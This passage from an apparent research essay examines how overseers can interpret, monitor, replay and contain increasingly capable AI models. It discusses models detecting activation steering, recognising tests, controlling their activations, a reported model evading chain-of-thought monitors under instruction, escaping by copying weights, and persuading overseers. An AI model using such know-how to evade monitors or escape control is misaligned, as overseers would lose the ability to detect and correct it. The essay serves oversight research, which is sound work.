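Olah pictured a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. It starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression that predicts house prices might add $2,000 for every square metre, and anyone can see what that number does. The curve then falls as models become more complicated. Olah thought this was because these models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused concepts that only partly match the right ones.

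With more capacity, a model can form the proper concepts and becomes easier to interpret again. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate one. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human ability. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but increasingly be ones that people don't have, which would make the models harder to interpret again.

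Olah seems to have imagined models becoming harder to understand gradually more than suddenly. When somebody asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go better than any human, he said he could only speculate. He hoped people could understand its concepts with effort, and he expected later systems to have concepts that would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but would take more and more work to learn.

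Hubinger suspected that the second fall would happen only if the overseer was an unaided human, since an overseer with AI assistants might keep up. Verbalizers are an early version of these assistants. But an assistant that could understand concepts humans can't would probably be about as capable as the model it read, and the overseers would have to trust it not to mislead them.

The curve is a conjecture, and its main example compares two image classifiers, AlexNet and InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is more capable but has only about a twelfth as many weights, so the curve describes ability rather than size. Most later studies compare models of different sizes, so they are at best indirect evidence for or against it.

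Some of that evidence fits the rising part of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps with the Jacobian lens worked more often on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than on the less capable Haiku 4.5, and GRAM separated knowledge more cleanly in larger models. Other results fit less well. On Kimi K3, the linear probes Hollinsworth and colleagues trained performed much worse than a more powerful probe, which suggests that some of the relevant information was in a form that simple tools couldn't read.

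Each study measures how well one tool works on one kind of question, which is much narrower than how well people understand a model. None of them tests the second fall, in which models develop concepts alien to people. Researchers could look for it in subjects where models already outperform people, since a model might develop such concepts in Go long before it does in office politics.

### Models that notice changes to their activations

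A model could more easily influence its readings if it had some access to its own activations. Anthropic published experiments on this question in October 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them in full.

In the main experiment, which resembles steering, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking it whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said so before the injection had affected any of its words, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own output.

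Lindsey then ran a more systematic test with directions for 50 randomly chosen words. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, did so before using the word, and stayed coherent. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to notice one. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones overwhelmed the model. For example, it reported seeing a tiny speck of dust when given a strong direction for dust.

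To check whether the added directions simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. Random directions had to be considerably stronger before the model detected any, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100.

In these experiments, the model had just read an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to notice the concept in 2 of 50 trials. A boxed model that nobody has told about steering would therefore probably miss most of what its overseers did to it, although Fornasiere and colleagues' results suggest that strong noise would be easier to detect.

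In another experiment relevant to replays with edited text, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the direction for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. So it was partly checking the word against its earlier activations. This might help explain why the models that Macar and colleagues studied often ignored sentences researchers had written into their reasoning, though nobody has tested the connection.

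Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The unrelated concept was more active than when he told them not to think about it. In the newest models it had faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on what they wrote. Every model he tested showed some difference between the two instructions, and the difference was often larger in less capable models. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) found that many of 25 open-weight models can partly control their own activations, which weakens the assumption behind activation monitors.

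It isn't clear that these abilities grow steadily with general capability. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, were the best at noticing injected concepts, but among the other models success had little to do with capability. Training after the initial text-prediction stage mattered a great deal. None of the models trained only to predict text detected injected concepts at a higher rate than they raised false alarms.

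Later work on open models supports this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports that the ability emerges when developers train a model to prefer some answers to others. The paper also describes work by Rivera and Africa, who used a small amount of extra training to teach models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. The models could name 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in this training, and they raised no false alarms. Models can therefore exceed Lindsey's 20%, and developers' choices could change the figure a lot without making a model more capable in general.

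Better introspection could also help overseers, since a model that reports its own states accurately could explain its behaviour better. Lindsey mentions this possibility and also that introspection might support more advanced deception, but both are speculation. The experiments show a limited and unreliable ability to introspect, and they don't show any model using it against its overseers.

### Recognising tests in small and large models

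A model can also mislead overseers without manipulating its activations if it recognises a test and changes its behaviour. If larger models are better at this, overseers should trust good behaviour less as models grow.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed a direction from 203 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggested a test and the other suggested ordinary use, and measured how well it separated 400 new prompts. The AUROC of the best layer moved further from 0.5 as models grew. The researchers described this trend as a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance from 0.5 by the same factor, and hoped to use it to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

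Their main analysis left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend. The researchers suspected that Qwen had seen test material during training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for signs that models had memorised these particular prompts and found none. He also tested more sizes within each family, and the trend disappeared:

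| Model | AUROC of the best layer | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The last column shows how often the model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test. Guessing would give 50%. Qwen 3B did no better than guessing, although a probe could separate the prompts fairly well. Larger Gemma models did worse on both measures.

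Manek also found that the best layer was near the end of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models but earlier in the larger ones. He cautiously suggests that large models may recognise a test more abstractly, from the context as a whole. At least one of his results may have a simpler explanation. Qwen 14B's best reading came from the vectors entering the first of its 48 layers, before attention had combined any of the tokens, so it can reflect only which words the prompt contains.

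The numbers are also less precise than they look. With 400 prompts, the AUROC of an uninformative direction would have a standard error of about 0.03, and both studies reported the best result from many layers. Gemma 27B's score of 0.586 may not be far above what picking the best layer could produce by chance.

In a broader comparison, size appears to have a minor influence. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The largest gain, on Gemma 2 9B, matches what the size trend would predict from a more than 200-fold increase in parameters. Letting models reason before they answered made no reliable difference. The best open model reached an AUROC of 0.714.

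Frontier models do better at detecting evaluations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a study of nine of them in which AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. The paper's own results show that a fixed set of questions can underestimate a model's awareness by up to 0.08, which is more than the effect of a tenfold increase in size. A study that asks every model the same questions could therefore show a false trend or hide a real one.

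*EvalDetectBench* also distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer, and measures only the ability. Overseers of a boxed model need to know about both, because a model that could recognise every test when asked, but never considered the question unprompted, would still behave naturally when tested.

Size may matter more for which cues reveal a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which covered models with roughly 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the smallest models respond mostly to format, such as a list of multiple-choice answers, and larger ones respond more to the situation the prompt describes. Rewriting the prompts worked less well on the larger models, while steering failed to suppress evaluation awareness in the smaller ones. If the pattern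 continues, overseers will depend more on their access to activations as models grow, because removing a list of answers from a prompt is much easier than making an invented company convincing.

### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor this way. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Under the card's definition, which *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces, this means that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less information that would reveal it.

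OpenAI also said that Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. The company had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in a code within ordinary text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. The measurements therefore show that the monitors have become less informative, not that the model has become more deceptive.

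The cause is harder to establish because Astra also has a new design. It is a looped transformer, which can pass its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more of its work without producing text. Forkast, a trade publication, links the less legible reasoning to this design. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning in text. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitoring chains of thought.

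Astra differs from its predecessor in both ability and design, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that an engineering decision can make a model harder for overseers to read, even without the alien concepts in Olah's conjecture. Overseers with access to the hardware could still record a looped model's activations on every pass and replay them later. But they would depend more on probes and verbalizers, and would have to check that tools built for ordinary transformers work on each pass.

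### Why replay doesn't depend on the model's intelligence

An exact replay requires no understanding of the model. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for everything the model receives and $s$ for the seed, the run is

$$y = F(\theta, x, s)$$

where $F$ is a long series of additions and multiplications. If the overseers supply the same three things and the processors add in the same order, $y$ will be the same. The processors do the same arithmetic for a nursery rhyme as for a plan to escape, and a more intelligent model has no extra influence over it, because everything the model thinks is a result of that arithmetic.

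A model can't tell an exact replay from the original run, because every activation is the same in both. If it suspected during the original run that somebody would replay it later, it would have exactly the same suspicion during the replay. It may detect an edited replay, though, if the edit looks odd to it.

More capable models tend to be larger, run on more processors and work for longer, which makes exact replay slower and harder. These are engineering problems caused by scale rather than intelligence, and developers reduced them considerably between 2025 and 2026.

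As models become more capable, replaying a run becomes less useful to overseers who want to interpret its activations. They could repeat the run a thousand times and get the same incomprehensible activations each time. Counting how often a bad outcome occurs is less affected. If overseers continue a run from a saved point with 300 different seeds and the model deletes its logs in 40 of the continuations, they have learned something important without interpreting any activations. They only need to recognise the bad outcome, which is easy for a deleted log and harder for a subtle flaw in a mathematical proof.

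Overseers can ablate a weight, or set it to zero, in any model as long as they control the machine, but they need to understand the model to choose the right weight.

These abilities work fully only while the model stays in the box. If it copied its weights to another computer, the overseers could still replay everything it did in the box. But they couldn't pause the outside copy, and they couldn't replay its runs because they wouldn't know what it was reading.

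### When overseers can't act on what they know

Overseers may lose the ability to act even while the hardware works perfectly. Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2016 that overseers should restrict communication with an untrusted AGI in stages. Under their proposal, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with it past some level of intelligence, because it might persuade or trick them. At a still higher level, people should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care.

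The paper doesn't say where either level lies. Its evidence for the first is a set of role-playing games in which people talked their way out of an imaginary box, and it offers none for the second. Ruthenis makes a stronger claim, also untested, that a superintelligence could compromise the tools that read it. If these conjectures are right, overseers can safely read less about a model as it becomes more capable, even though they need to know more about it.

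Alarms also become harder to act on when halting the model is more expensive. If only 1 alarm in 100 is right, as in the earlier example of a rare behaviour, a halt that costs $10,000 makes sense only when a correct alarm prevents more than $1 million of damage. If the company comes to depend on the model and a halt costs $1 million, a correct alarm would have to prevent more than $100 million of damage. The overseers would then have a reason to ignore an alarm they would once have acted on, even though the probe and the model's honesty haven't changed. Pausing with a snapshot reduces this cost.

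Alexey Turchin, an independent researcher, expected cost to limit containment from the start. His *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) estimated that a complete containment system could take hundreds or thousands of people several years and billions of dollars to build, and could be obsolete as soon as a new kind of AI appeared. He thought developers in a race were unlikely to pay for it. He also pointed out that an AI with no connection to the outside world would be of little use beyond abstract problems.

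### Limited ability and limited use

Turchin proposed keeping the AI below a certain level of ability and using it only a limited number of times. He compares this to a nuclear power station, whose operators keep the chain reaction steady rather than trying to contain an explosion.

If each use has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them safely is

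$$(1-p)^n$$

Turchin's example is an AI that answers 1,000 questions, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each time. The chance that nothing goes wrong is about 90%. If a more capable AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per question, that chance would fall to 37%. To keep it at 90%, the AI's owners could ask only about 100 questions. Turchin therefore recommends saving the most capable system for problems that need it. For example, it could write a narrow program to do the long search for new drugs.

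He suggests that a system equal to about ten people working together would be both useful and controllable, while one equal to more than a thousand could break most defences. He calls the figure ten an intuitive bet, based on the number of people a manager typically supervises. No measurement supports either number. He concedes that a single scale of intelligence is misleading, because a moderately intelligent system with coding skills, money and internet access may be more dangerous than a cleverer one without them.

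It isn't obvious what counts as one use of a boxed language model. Turchin counts each answer, or each move in a game, so an agent that takes 200 steps would count as 200 uses. Feeding recorded tokens back through a model shouldn't count, because the model generates nothing new, but each resampled continuation should. Bogdan and colleagues' method needs 14,000 continuations for one long maths solution. If each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of completing them all safely would be only about 25%. The real risk must be far lower when a program counts the answers and nobody reads the text, so overseers should automate as much of the work as they can when resampling a capable model on this scale.

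Turchin also argues that many weak defences can add up to a strong one. If an AI has a 90% chance of defeating each of 30 measures, and the measures fail independently, it has only a 4% chance of defeating them all. Assuming independence is generous, because one event, such as persuading the head of the project, could disable every measure at once. If there were a 10% chance of such an event, the AI's chance of defeating all the measures would rise to about 14%. A more capable model is more likely to find a way to do this. Turchin concluded that such a system could help to contain AI at around human level, but not a superintelligence.

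One of his arguments is that an AI can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to, so overseers should be able to read that decision in its activations, though perhaps for as little as a millisecond. Replay makes the short window less of a problem, because overseers can recompute the activations for every token and search them at leisure, as long as the model did no irreversible harm in the meantime. But the argument assumes that the model makes such a decision, and it might not if training had gradually made concealment habitual.

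### Reliable detection and useful detection

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not provide a highly reliable way to detect deception in superintelligent systems. He had once believed that it might, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would presumably find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. Many of his colleagues found this reasoning compelling. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently called understanding an AI's thoughts a task of overriding importance.

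Nanda thought interpretability also fails the standard this argument sets for tests of behaviour. Even if a model hides nothing, the tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Finding a mechanism for deception would be good evidence of deception, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because nobody knows how much of a model they would have to understand to rule it out. Most of the best results also come from small or outdated models, and a capable model might learn to organise its computation in ways the tools can't read.

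He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Researchers are far from meeting it. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 deceptive plans, they would have to test it on about 3,000 genuine ones without a miss, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda have pointed out that researchers have very few examples they can be sure are genuine.

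Nanda still wanted the research to continue. Dangerous systems short of superintelligence will probably come first, and an imperfect tool could help control them. Probes could serve as a first layer of defence. Interpretability can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour that people then confirm by other means, as Anthropic's auditors did with the Russian replies. He was less confident about the distant future, because large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries he couldn't predict.

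His forecast is a judgement about where research is heading, not a research finding, and it mainly concerns reading a model's internals. Some of the alternatives he recommends, such as editing a model's reasoning or asking the same question of many copies that can't communicate, depend on overseers controlling the machine and require much less understanding of what happens inside the model.

How much another monitoring tool adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text misses 10% of deceptive runs and a probe that reads its activations misses 30%. If their failures are unrelated, only 3% of deceptive runs get past both. If the probe catches only runs that the text monitor also catches, 10% still get through. A more capable model could raise the share that gets past both from 3% towards 10% without making either tool much worse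 on average, for instance if its activations were hardest to read in the same runs in which it wrote carefully.

If two layers each miss 3% and their failures are unrelated, together they would miss about 1 in 1,000, which meets Nanda's standard. Researchers could check each layer with about 100 genuine examples, but they would also have to show that the failures are unrelated in the model they want to contain. Testing that directly means counting the runs that both layers miss, which again takes about 3,000 examples.
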